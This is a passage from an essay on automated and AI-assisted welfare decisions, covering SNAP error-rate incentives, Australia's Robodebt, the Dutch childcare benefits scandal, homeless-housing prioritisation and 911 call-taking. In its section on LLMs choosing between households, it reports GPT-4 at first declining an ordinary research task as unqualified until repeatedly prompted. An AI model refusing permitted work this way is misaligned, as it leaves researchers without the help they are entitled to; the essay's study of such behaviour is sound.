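A mismatch between two records can come from a typing error, a late payslip or a lie. A clerk can try to tell these apart with a phone call, but often does so badly and sometimes with prejudice. MiDAS did not distinguish between them, and 93 percent of the reviewed findings were wrong, so an accusation was very weak evidence that someone had cheated.

### Why a lower error rate can mean more refusals

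American states now have a strong financial reason to automate again. The federal government used to pay the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of the benefits themselves, depending on the rate. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, and based on that year's figures, 35 states could have to pay. The act also cut the federal contribution to administrative costs (Ballotpedia, *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions*), so states have to reduce errors with less federal money for staff.

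The error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, which are mostly honest mistakes. It leaves out eligible people whom the state turned away, because the government measures those cases separately. An official therefore risks raising the rate by approving a doubtful file, but not by refusing it.

Suppose, for example, that a state pays 1,000 households $300 a month each, or $300,000 in all. A hundred of them have irregular earnings, and the office gets each of their payments wrong by $200, for $20,000 of errors. Mistakes in the other 900 cases add $10,000, so the error rate is 10 percent. The office then demands so many payslips that 50 of the households with irregular earnings give up. It now pays out $285,000 with $20,000 of errors, so its error rate falls to 7 percent. The state would owe a smaller share of the bill without calculating any case more accurately, and all 50 households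 that gave up might have been entitled to help.

The incentive also rewards states that get those earnings right, but demanding more proof is easier and puts most of the burden on the applicant. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* argues that a programme can't be called successful if it is accurate on paper but fails to reach people in need.

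SNAP has shrunk quickly since the law passed. Michigan Public's *Over 4 million people are no longer receiving food aid* (2026) estimates that more than 4 million people left the programme between July 2025 and April 2026. The act changed much else about SNAP, so nobody can attribute the drop to error rates, let alone to AI. But ProPublica reports that Arizona, where an underfunded agency ran the changes, lost nearly 47 percent of its recipients, while Florida, with the next largest loss, lost less than 16 percent. A gap that wide under one federal law probably has a good deal to do with how offices handle paperwork.

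### AI checks on food aid in 2026

States have turned to AI mainly to find mistakes before they pay benefits. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for inconsistencies in a case before a worker approves it. In three months it carried out 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential errors, an average of less than $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

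Nevada paid about $1 million for a tool from the software company SAS that scores potential errors by risk, so that staff can check the most likely ones first. SAS says the tool helped find $130,000 a month in overpayments in its first two months. If those overpayments were real and would have continued, the tool would pay for itself within eight months. Nevada says the tool has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia bought the same product for nearly $900,000 and expects to have it fully running by early 2027, and Florida's legislature approved $4 million for machine learning to cut the state's error rate. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes such systems as untested, and states have published little evidence to the contrary. The reported savings come from the agencies and the seller, and they don't show what happened to households flagged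 by mistake.

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that people still make the decisions. A Michigan spokesperson said that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which decides veterans' benefit claims, similarly promised in July 2026 that AI would not replace human claims processors (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Representative Nikki Budzinski replied that some employees say the department's claims technology gives them incorrect information. Staff can correct such errors only if they have time to read the file themselves, so the promise means less if the department has too few staff, a concern Democrats have raised.

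Indiana also kept the final decision in state hands, but that did not help Young. The protection depends on whether the official can find out why a record looks wrong and feels free to overrule the software. Automation bias and the new law both make that harder. A caseworker who dismisses a correct flag may cost her state money, while asking for one more payslip costs the state nothing but may leave the household without food aid for a month.

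### The case for automating anyway

Human-run offices made most of the errors that the new tools are meant to catch. Underpayments leave families with less food than the law promises, and backlogs make them wait for it. Software can check every calculation, which an overstretched office cannot do by hand. According to Stratman in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits*, New York City uses AI to spot mismatched figures before a worker processes the case. Catching an error at that stage can spare a household a delay or a later demand for repayment.

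Even Eubanks, a fierce critic of Indiana's system, thinks automated eligibility could lower barriers and spare people the judgment and stigma that often come with a caseworker. She argues that it fails because American welfare programs use computers to assess who deserves help. Her favourite counterexample is Social Security, which automated its payments successfully because it counts work credits and doesn't examine people's current circumstances. She would stop means-testing welfare.

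That explains why some programmes are easier to automate than others, but it seems too pessimistic about the rest. Much of what went wrong in Indiana had little to do with judging who deserved help. Faxes went missing, calls went unanswered, and notices did not specify which document was missing. Software could fix all of these problems without judging anybody. Wu and Meyer cite research showing that many people leave SNAP because they miss a deadline, while they still qualify. A tool that can spot a missing payslip could just as easily tell the applicant which one it is, or prompt a worker to ring the employer. States could find out whether their tools do this by publishing wrongful denials alongside payment errors, and by counting how many flagged households later turn out to have been eligible.

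## Debt recovery in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and worked much like Michigan's MiDAS, but on a national scale. It told hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients that they owed money, and left them to prove otherwise. Over roughly the same years, the Dutch tax office ruined thousands of families by reclaiming childcare benefits. The Dutch process was much less automated, with officials handling the files and judges reviewing many of the decisions.

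### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, which recipients report as they go. The tax office holds the total that each employer paid the person over a year or part of one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each. Where the average was higher, the welfare agency asked the person for evidence that they had not under-reported. If they didn't provide it, the agency demanded the supposedly overpaid benefit back.

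None of this needed AI. In a hypothetical case, a woman earned A$13,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian financial year, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. She correctly reported earning nothing while on benefits, but her employer, as the law allowed, gave the tax office the whole financial year as her period of employment.

| | July to December | January to June |
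|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Receiving benefits | No | Yes |
| False overpayment per fortnight | None | A$244 |

The last figure follows from the income test for Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit. In 2011–12, one of the years Robodebt covered, a recipient could earn A$62 a fortnight without losing anything. Each dollar between A$62 and A$250 reduced the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. An income of A$500 would therefore have reduced her payment by (188 × 0.50) + (250 × 0.60) = A$244. Although she owed nothing, 13 fortnights on benefits produce a debt of A$3,172, which the scheme's automatic 10 percent penalty raises to about A$3,489.

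Someone who earned A$500 every fortnight all year, and hid it while on benefits for the second half, would also have a total of A$13,000 but would really owe A$3,172. The tax office's total is the same in both cases, but a payslip or a call to the employer can show the difference.

Robodebt left that work to the recipient. This went badly, according to the overview of the official inquiry into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The agency wrote to people about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

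Replying could make things worse. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual income total because it was correct, and the system then averaged it and charged them. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online process. The notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could hardly find the mistake.

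### What compliance officers had done before

For years before Robodebt, the agency had compared its records with the tax office's, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason to look at the file. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation, and if necessary required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched what they earned.

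These steps involved hidden moral judgments. An officer had to decide whether an explanation was believable, whether to trust the employer's dates, and how much effort to spend before holding someone responsible for a gap. Officers also had legal powers over employers that recipients lacked. A former waiter who was on bad terms with the restaurant, or embarrassed to reveal that he had claimed benefits, might never get his payslips by asking.

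The old system's obvious weakness was that it reached few people. The agency had identified 866,857 possible overpayments for three financial years, and at 20,000 a year, checking them all would have taken more than four decades. Some of those people had certainly been overpaid, but a discrepancy did not prove an overpayment, and the files that officers had already picked probably contained most of the recoverable money. The government nevertheless expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt.

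The agency removed the check before it automated the process. During 2015 it ran a manual version in which staff raised debts from the same tax data whenever a recipient did not respond, and their instructions no longer required them to find out what had happened. Automation then allowed the agency to send 20,000 letters a week. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in February 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, emailed the head of her department to warn of "a very dramatic change" in how the agency assessed income and calculated debts.

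### Why it lasted four years

Australian law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, because someone with no money this fortnight needs help now. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out this rule in 2014, before the scheme began. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention income averaging and falsely said that the way the agency assessed income would not change.

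By early 2017, newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and one article linked the scheme to a young man's suicide. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme that year. Officials gave him a misleading account of the legal advice, and he concluded that the software's rules reflected the law. Ministers cited his report for the next two years whenever someone questioned the scheme.

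Several members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals cancelled debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a given fortnight. The agency complied with each order and did not appeal, but it kept averaging earnings for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not cite them.

The government did not ask its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, whether averaging was lawful until 2019, when recipients took the scheme to the Federal Court. He advised that averaged data alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped relying on it, and the court declared that such data could not establish a debt.

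### Refunds, settlements and inquiries

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

A royal commission, an independent inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and "neither fair nor legal". She found that officials had concealed its lack of a legal basis, and that there was very little welfare fraud, although ministers had suggested otherwise for years.

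The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for a legal framework for automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms so that outside experts could check them, and a body with the power to audit such systems. It also recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and consider people's circumstances before collecting a debt. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government accepted 56 of the recommendations, some only in principle.

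The commission's evidence also reopened the question of compensation. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each. The earlier settlement was for A$112 million. SBS puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for.

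Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to exempt robodebt compensation from income tests, so payments for a false debt won't reduce anyone's current benefits. The money is due before the end of the year, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the class action's funder has since taken a dispute over its own share to an appeals court.

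Holding individuals responsible has proved harder. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution, because key admissions made to it can't be used in a criminal trial.

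### The Dutch rule

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can get a benefit that covers part of the cost, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax office pays the benefit in advance, based on the parents' estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settles the amount afterwards.

For years, the tax office treated payment of the parents' share as a condition for the whole benefit. Suppose a family's childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 percent, leaving the parents to pay €1,000. They can prove they paid only €800. On a proportional reading of the law, their proven costs are €9,800, the benefit should have been €8,820, and they owe €180. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they were entitled to nothing and must return €9,000. A missing signature or an incomplete contract with a childminder could have the same result.

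Most benefit recipients don't have €9,000. The tax office could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually ruled out an affordable repayment plan. The label is a judgment about fault, like "failure to cooperate" in Indiana, and officials applied it widely without establishing what the parent had intended. Families went deeply into debt, and some lost their homes or jobs.

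Political pressure made officials less lenient. In 2013 Dutch television reported that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming benefits with false registrations, and politicians of most parties demanded a tougher approach to fraud. Special teams then investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers before examining each family's case. In 2017 the Dutch national ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 such families and recommended compensation. His report was much better than that of his Australian counterpart, who had cleared Robodebt the same year, but most of the affected Dutch parents still had to wait years for help.

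### A score that chose whom to check

From 2013 the tax office also used a risk-classification model, software that learned from past cases and scored each application on how likely it was to be wrong. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.

Citizenship has limited relevance to a benefit claim. Foreign applicants need lawful residence, which an official can check directly. Using non-Dutch nationality as a general warning sign exposes people who meet this condition to more scrutiny. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who received a high-scoring file were not told why the model had selected it. They knew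 only that something was supposedly wrong, which is a poor starting point for an open-minded check.

The model's discrimination was a serious wrong in itself, but the all-or-nothing rule made it ruinous. The model could not itself reclaim a benefit, and many affected families came to the tax office's attention in other ways, including investigations of childminding agencies. Random selection would have spread the checks more fairly, but the selected families would still have faced a €9,000 bill over a €200 discrepancy. If the law had been applied proportionally, a biased score would have led to unfair scrutiny and perhaps a €180 bill.

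### Judges who saw no room for mercy

When parents appealed, a person usually read their file, but this seldom helped. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the benefits law for years, and lower courts generally followed it. Dutch administrative law has a general principle that the harm a decision causes must not be out of proportion to its purpose, but the Council held that the benefits law was too strict to allow the principle to be applied.

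In October 2019 the Council of State changed its position and decided that parents who had paid part of their costs could keep part of the benefit, and that the tax office could weigh a family's interests before demanding the full amount. The law had not changed, so it had presumably always allowed this, although the court had ruled for years that it did not. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to its harsh interpretation for too long.

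The judges had reasons to rule strictly, since parliament had wanted strict enforcement and a court that softens a clear statute can end up making policy. Following precedent also treats like cases alike, and the earlier evidence on inconsistent examiners gives some reason to value that. But every parent got the same disproportionate result. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the affair had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised the courts and parliament as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month.

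### Compensation in 2026

The Dutch state responded to the scandal with generous compensation and only light checks. It cancelled debts and offered every parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000, even if their loss was smaller. Parents with larger losses could then claim more.

By October 2026 about 70,000 people had come forward and the state had recognised 44,000 of them, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The budget is approaching €12 billion. The minister responsible, Sandra Palmen, was one of the tax office lawyers who warned early about the injustice. She wants to finish by the end of 2027, though thousands of objections are outstanding.

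The number of families harmed is uncertain. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said that the state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, no more than about 24,000 of those recognised were real victims, though others may never have applied. The finance ministry did not directly deny the claim, but said that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file. It does not plan to reassess the files or ask for the money back.

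After what had happened, officials understandably may not have wanted to demand proof from these parents again. But NRC found that the cases wrongly recognised through this leniency delayed help for the real victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this too.

The remaining work mostly concerns extra damages. Parents can enter their losses on a government website and may get an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The foundation completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the deadline. Since both routes use the same principles for damages, many parents apparently prefer to wait longer so that someone will hear them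 out.

Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that most observers expect the state to miss its target, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million. The state's liability may also grow. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions from 3 December, cites a ruling published in late November that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

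### What a hardship clause can and cannot do

A hardship clause legally permits an official to make an exception, without having to disguise it, when a rule would cause serious unfairness in a particular case. The Dutch benefits law had no such clause when parents needed it. Parliament added one in 2020, together with more proportionate rules for recovering money.

Such clauses are usually vague on purpose, because legislators cannot list every unfair case in advance. The vagueness also makes governments hesitate to include them, since officials may disagree about what counts as hardship, as they did in Rotterdam, and people with a lawyer or a persuasive story may benefit most. If the same hardship keeps appearing, the rule probably needs to change. Thousands of Dutch families faced bills far out of proportion to their mistakes because of a bad reading of the law, and granting each family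 an exception would have been a slow way to fix that.

A clause also does little for someone whose debt is false. Australian law already allowed the agency to waive a debt in "special circumstances", provided these went beyond financial hardship alone and the person had not knowingly misled it. But the woman who earned A$13,000 before claiming benefits needed someone to find out when her job had ended, which was the compliance officer's task before Robodebt.

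The Dutch system had the opposite problem. An official could correctly establish that a parent had paid €800 instead of €1,000 and still send a bill for €9,000, because the tax office and the courts read the law as allowing nothing else. Putting a person back into Robodebt would have helped only if that person had the time and authority to investigate. More Dutch officials would not have helped until they had permission to be lenient.

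An AI agent could plausibly do much of the investigating, such as reading files, writing to employers and comparing payslips with reported earnings, for far more than 20,000 people a year. Deciding when a correct debt is too harsh is a different task, and a hardship clause gives an agent as little guidance on that as it gives an official.

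## Choosing who gets scarce housing

When a Dutch official cancelled one family's unfair debt, no other family had to pay it. But American cities have too few places for homeless people, so giving one to a household leaves another waiting. An official who knows everything about both households still has to choose between them.

The help ranges from a shelter bed for the night to a permanent home. *HUD's FY2026 Continuum of Care Program Competition* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes three longer-term options. Transitional housing gives people a place to live, with support, and rapid rehousing helps them pay rent, both for up to 24 months. Permanent supportive housing has no time limit and is for households in which someone has a disability.

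### A questionnaire and a points total

Since 2012 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required the communities it funds to assess people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first, according to USC's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023*, a study of the tools used in Los Angeles. Many communities chose the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. Its version for single adults has about 35 questions, covering how long the person has been homeless, chronic illness, nights in jail, and whether the person exchanges sex for money. The answers produce a score from 0 to 17. A score of 3 or less means low priority, and 8 or more means high priority and qualifies the person for permanent supportive housing.

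Someone had to decide which misfortunes add points, so the total reflects moral judgments that the caseworker never sees. OrgCode, the consultancy that launched the tool with the nonprofit Community Solutions in 2013, wanted to replace worse methods, including first come, first served and housing as a reward for good behaviour. It meant the score to be one piece of information among several, followed by a fuller assessment. But anyone could download the questionnaire for free and use it without training, and many communities based their decisions on the score alone. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines when matching people to types of housing. The National Alliance to End Homelessness's *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (2022) suggests that some lacked the resources to do more.

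The score also depends on what people are willing to tell a stranger. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) summarises research that found the tool's reliability poor to questionable. Results were more consistent when the same provider repeated an assessment than when a different one did, so it matters who handles the case, as it does with disability examiners. *Coordinated Entry Systems* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) found lower average scores for people of colour than for white people in data from four communities. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) reports that Black people also tended to score lower in Los Angeles, and that an information packet told case managers not to volunteer the score or explain how it worked. OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase the tool out. It agreed that it had not designed the tool with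 racial equity in mind, but said its advisers had warned that scoring people by race or gender would break fair housing law.

### The most vulnerable or those who gain most

Even if a score measured vulnerability perfectly, vulnerability might not be the right thing to measure. Suppose one transitional housing place is free. Household A has an 80 percent chance of becoming homeless again within two years if it gets only emergency shelter, and a 70 percent chance if it gets the place. For household B, the figures are 50 and 20 percent. A would get the place if the most vulnerable household came first. Choosing by outcome would give it to the household it would help most, which is B, because the place would lower B's risk by 30 percentage points and A's by only 10. Across 100 such choices, choosing by outcome would prevent about 20 more returns to homelessness.

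That is a strong argument for B, but it treats all returns to homelessness as equally bad. Household A may be much sicker, and someone in it could die if they became homeless again. A city that always chose by outcome might also leave people who are hard to help waiting for years. Medicine has the same dispute. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tests LLMs on healthcare decisions, lists maximising benefit, helping the worst off and equal treatment among the standard principles. Equal treatment could justify a lottery.

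Caseworkers face pressure to follow both principles. Federal policy directs them to serve the most vulnerable, while funders often judge their agencies by how many households stay housed.

The outcome principle is also harder to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a household if it had not been housed. One large US county sorts people into housing queues by a risk score computed from administrative records. Such a score can identify who is likely to become homeless without showing whom housing would help. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) proposes adding some randomness to such queues to find out.

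### What caseworkers did without a formula

In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) studied 12,546 placements in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, before the city adopted vulnerability scores. They trained short decision trees, flow charts with at most four questions about a household, to predict which service each household got. The trees correctly predicted about three-quarters of the placements, and the researchers treated the other 3,065 as uses of discretion.

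These included 688 households that got transitional housing although the trees predicted shelter. The researchers compared them with 1,000 random groups of 688 households for which the trees also predicted shelter. The 688 were less vulnerable than the random groups, but a separate statistical model estimated that they gained more from transitional housing. Caseworkers never saw those estimates, so they seem to have recognised from experience who would benefit.

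Another 749 households went to shelters although the trees predicted transitional housing. They too were less vulnerable than average, but their estimated loss was about the same as a random group's. Caseworkers were apparently better at identifying who would benefit from a place than who would lose little without one.

This is encouraging evidence for human judgment, but it has weaknesses. When a four-question flow chart fails to predict a placement, the reason may be a vacancy or a client's refusal rather than a caseworker's insight. Clients who present themselves well might also be less vulnerable and more likely to stay housed, so caseworkers could have responded to charm and got good results by luck.

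A more complex model predicted the placements much better than the short trees did, which the researchers take as a sign that caseworkers were consistent. But consistent treatment can still be unfair. In the short trees, men on very low incomes got transitional housing if they had called the hotline before or were under 23, while most women whose need was at all urgent went to shelters. The researchers suggest that the men may have had more addiction or illness, but if they did not, the caseworkers were consistently favoring men over women.

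The timing of exceptions also matters. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) assumes that a caseworker can depart from the standard choice only a limited number of times. Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and can depart from it once. In half of all decisions, the less vulnerable household would gain more from the place, by 20 points on average. Saving the exception for the second decision is then worth 10 points on average, so the caseworker should use it on the first only for a larger gain. In the St. Louis records, caseworkers departed from the usual pattern more often when places had just opened up, and most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the calendar effect, but a household's chances may still have depended on the day it turned up.

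### Asking language models to choose

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether LLMs could make these choices. They began with ten pairs of household profiles from an earlier experiment by Amanda Kube and others, in which 458 people recruited online chose who should get transitional housing. Eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama, were asked to choose between the households in each pair ten times under each of four conditions. GPT-4 at first declined, saying it was not qualified, which would count as escalation if a caseworker did it. The researchers kept prompting it until it chose.

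When the models saw only the household's details, they favoured the higher-risk household in some pairs and the lower-risk one in others, much as the people had. When they saw only predictions of who would become homeless again, each model applied one principle. Seven of the eight favoured the lower-risk household, and GPT-3.5 almost always favoured the higher-risk one. The researchers called favouring the lower-risk household outcome-oriented, but that household does not always gain the most. For example, a household whose risk falls from 10 percent to 5 gains less than either A or B.

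An agency that switched from one model to another could therefore reverse its policy on who comes first without anyone deciding to.

The second experiment was closer to the real job. Each model had to produce a complete ranking of households, using questionnaires from 1,584 St. Louis households from 2021 to 2024. LLMs rank long lists badly, so the researchers showed them two households at a time and combined the answers with a method called rank centrality.

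For example, suppose a model compares three households, A, B and C, in pairs, four times per pair. A beats B three times, A beats C three times, and B beats C three times. Now imagine a token that moves from household to household. It moves only to households that have beaten the one it is on, and more often to those with more wins against that household.

| Token is at | Chance of moving to A | Chance of moving to B | Chance of moving to C |
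|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | – | 1/4 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |

Over a long walk the token spends 7 of every 18 steps at A, 6 at B and 5 at C, so the ranking is A, B, C. The method can also rank two households that the model never compared with each other, by using their results against other households. This let the researchers use a random 40 percent of the possible pairs.

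They measured agreement between two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. For *n* households it equals 1 − 6*S*/(*n*³ − *n*), where *S* is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If one run ranks three households A, B, C and a second ranks them B, A, C, then A and B have each moved one place, so *S* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

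| Group | Households | Two Llama runs | Two DeepSeek runs | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

The same model produced very different rankings when given the same records twice. For young people, DeepSeek's two rankings were practically unrelated. The effects of individual factors also changed, so that living in a car had a slight effect in Llama's first ranking of families and a clear effect in the opposite direction in its second. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings, whereas a caseworker could ask about them.

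The models' agreement with the VI-SPDAT was close to zero, and it was similarly low with St. Louis's other official score, which measures medical frailty. The VI-SPDAT has its own faults, so a model that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong. The low agreement is also partly due to the prompt, which mentioned household need and asked who should get transitional housing but never told the models to put the most vulnerable first.

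The researchers also checked how well each ranking predicted which households got intensive help. Their measure is the chance that a ranking places a randomly chosen household that got help above one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT, the official score, reached 0.69, Llama about 0.62, the frailty score 0.60 and DeepSeek just over 0.5. For families and young people, every method scored between 0.51 and 0.57, little better than guessing. Caseworkers' decisions and the supply of vacancies evidently mattered far more than any of these rankings, even though scores like the VI-SPDAT were supposed to guide the queue under federal policy.

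### What changed in the 2026 test

The ranking experiment used two small models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion, because the confidential records could not leave the researchers' computers. Both models were already old in 2025, and nobody had trained them for the task, so the results can't show how well the much larger models behind the agents of 2026 would do.

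A follow-up, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even the small models could be far more stable. It used the same St. Louis records, but with a new prompt that defined vulnerability and asked for a short justification, and it set the models to answer with little randomness. Llama's two runs now put at least 94 percent of pairs in the same order (Kendall's tau between 0.88 and 0.92). This was the same Llama model as before, so most of the earlier instability probably came from how the researchers had used it. Rankings of 500 emergency department patients were about as stable.

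The models' choices were still sometimes circular, putting A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. These loops occurred in roughly 2 to 5 percent of sets of three households, depending on the model and the group. When they occur, a household's place depends partly on how the ranking method breaks the loop. Qwen, a Chinese model, was generally the most stable from run to run but produced the most loops. Models also occasionally chose one household and wrote a justification for the other, so the researchers used a second model to determine which answer was meant.

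Stability is also much easier than a good ranking. A model that always put women last, for example, would pass both tests. The follow-up did not compare the models' rankings with the official scores or with caseworkers' decisions, so it can't show that the models had got better at recognising need.

The new prompt also settled the moral question, oddly, by defining the more vulnerable household as the one more likely to need services again within two years even after getting help. That definition still puts A before B, but it would also give priority to a household that the help does nothing for. A caseworker might notice this and object, while a model that follows its instructions would apply the definition to the whole queue.

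Anyone writing such a prompt for a real agency will also have to keep up with politics. HUD's 2026 funding notice tells communities to favour projects that promote self-sufficiency and treatment, and gives credit for requiring residents to take part in services. It scores projects rather than households, but it moves some way back towards treating housing as something people earn. A court struck the notice down in August, and an appeals court let it proceed in September. On 20 November a federal judge in Rhode Island again ruled against HUD's changes, according to the National Homelessness Law Center's *Court strikes down Trump administration's homelessness policies for the fourth time* (2026). The centre, which represented the plaintiffs, says the changes would have made at least 97,000 people homeless again.

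## Emergency dispatchers and child-protection call screeners

A call-taker at 911, the American emergency number, has seconds to decide how urgent a problem is, and can't see the person who has it. Screeners at child-protection hotlines have a little longer to decide whether the agency will investigate a report that a child may be in danger. Both depend heavily on what a caller says, and callers can be frightened, mistaken or spiteful.

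### What a script leaves open

A call-taker has to turn a caller's words into an incident type from a fixed list in the dispatch centre's software. Each type has a priority that affects how many vehicles go and how fast they drive. A dispatcher, who at some centres is also the call-taker, then radios the details to a crew.

Many centres use a script for medical calls. The call-taker reads out set questions, and the answers determine the incident type. *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (Gillooly, 2020) cites a study in which call-takers using such a protocol correctly coded 98.5 percent of calls about obvious or expected deaths. That is a high rate, but obvious deaths are among the clearest calls. If the script asks whether a patient is breathing normally and the caller answers "sort of", the call-taker still has to decide what that means.

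Police call-takers have less guidance. The National Emergency Number Association, which publishes model policies, recommends asking for the location, a call-back number, the type of emergency, the time, any hazards and who is involved. It does not explain how to classify the answers when the caller is unsure. Gillooly, who has worked as a call-taker, told Andrea Grant that a mental-health call might be coded as a "suicidal subject", a "welfare check" or an "emotionally disturbed person". Each code has a different priority, and the call-taker often has seconds to pick one.

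The call-taker also decides how far to believe the caller. Bean et al. (2026), in *From 911 Caller to Suspect*, asked police officers and laypeople for their impressions of callers. Participants mentioned the caller's emotions more than anything else, and they were less suspicious of callers who seemed urgent and emotional. Police also found male callers more suspicious than female callers with the same script. These findings don't show how dispatchers react, but a dispatcher who reacted the same way would be slower to trust a calm man than a distraught woman.

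Leaving out part of a call can be as serious as disbelieving it. In 2014 a caller in Cleveland reported someone in a park with a gun, adding that he was "probably a juvenile" and the gun "probably fake". The dispatcher passed on neither remark, and an officer shot and killed 12-year-old Tamir Rice. Gillooly also describes an experiment by Paul Taylor, who sent officers to a possible trespass in a firearms simulator, where a man pulled a phone from his pocket. Six percent of officers shot him when dispatch had mentioned that he was on his phone, and the rate was about ten times as high when dispatch had warned that he might be holding a gun.

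Call-takers learn in training that sending too much help is a smaller mistake than sending too little. That makes sense for a suspected heart attack but less sense for police calls, because armed officers who arrive expecting violence are themselves a danger. Older studies that Gillooly cites found that, at some centres, officers downgraded 20 to 40 percent of crime calls once they reached the scene.

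### The call about Henry Louis Gates

On 16 July 2009 the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr. came home to Cambridge, Massachusetts, from a trip abroad and found his front door jammed. He and his driver pushed it open. A woman called 911 to report what an older passer-by had noticed and what she had seen herself.

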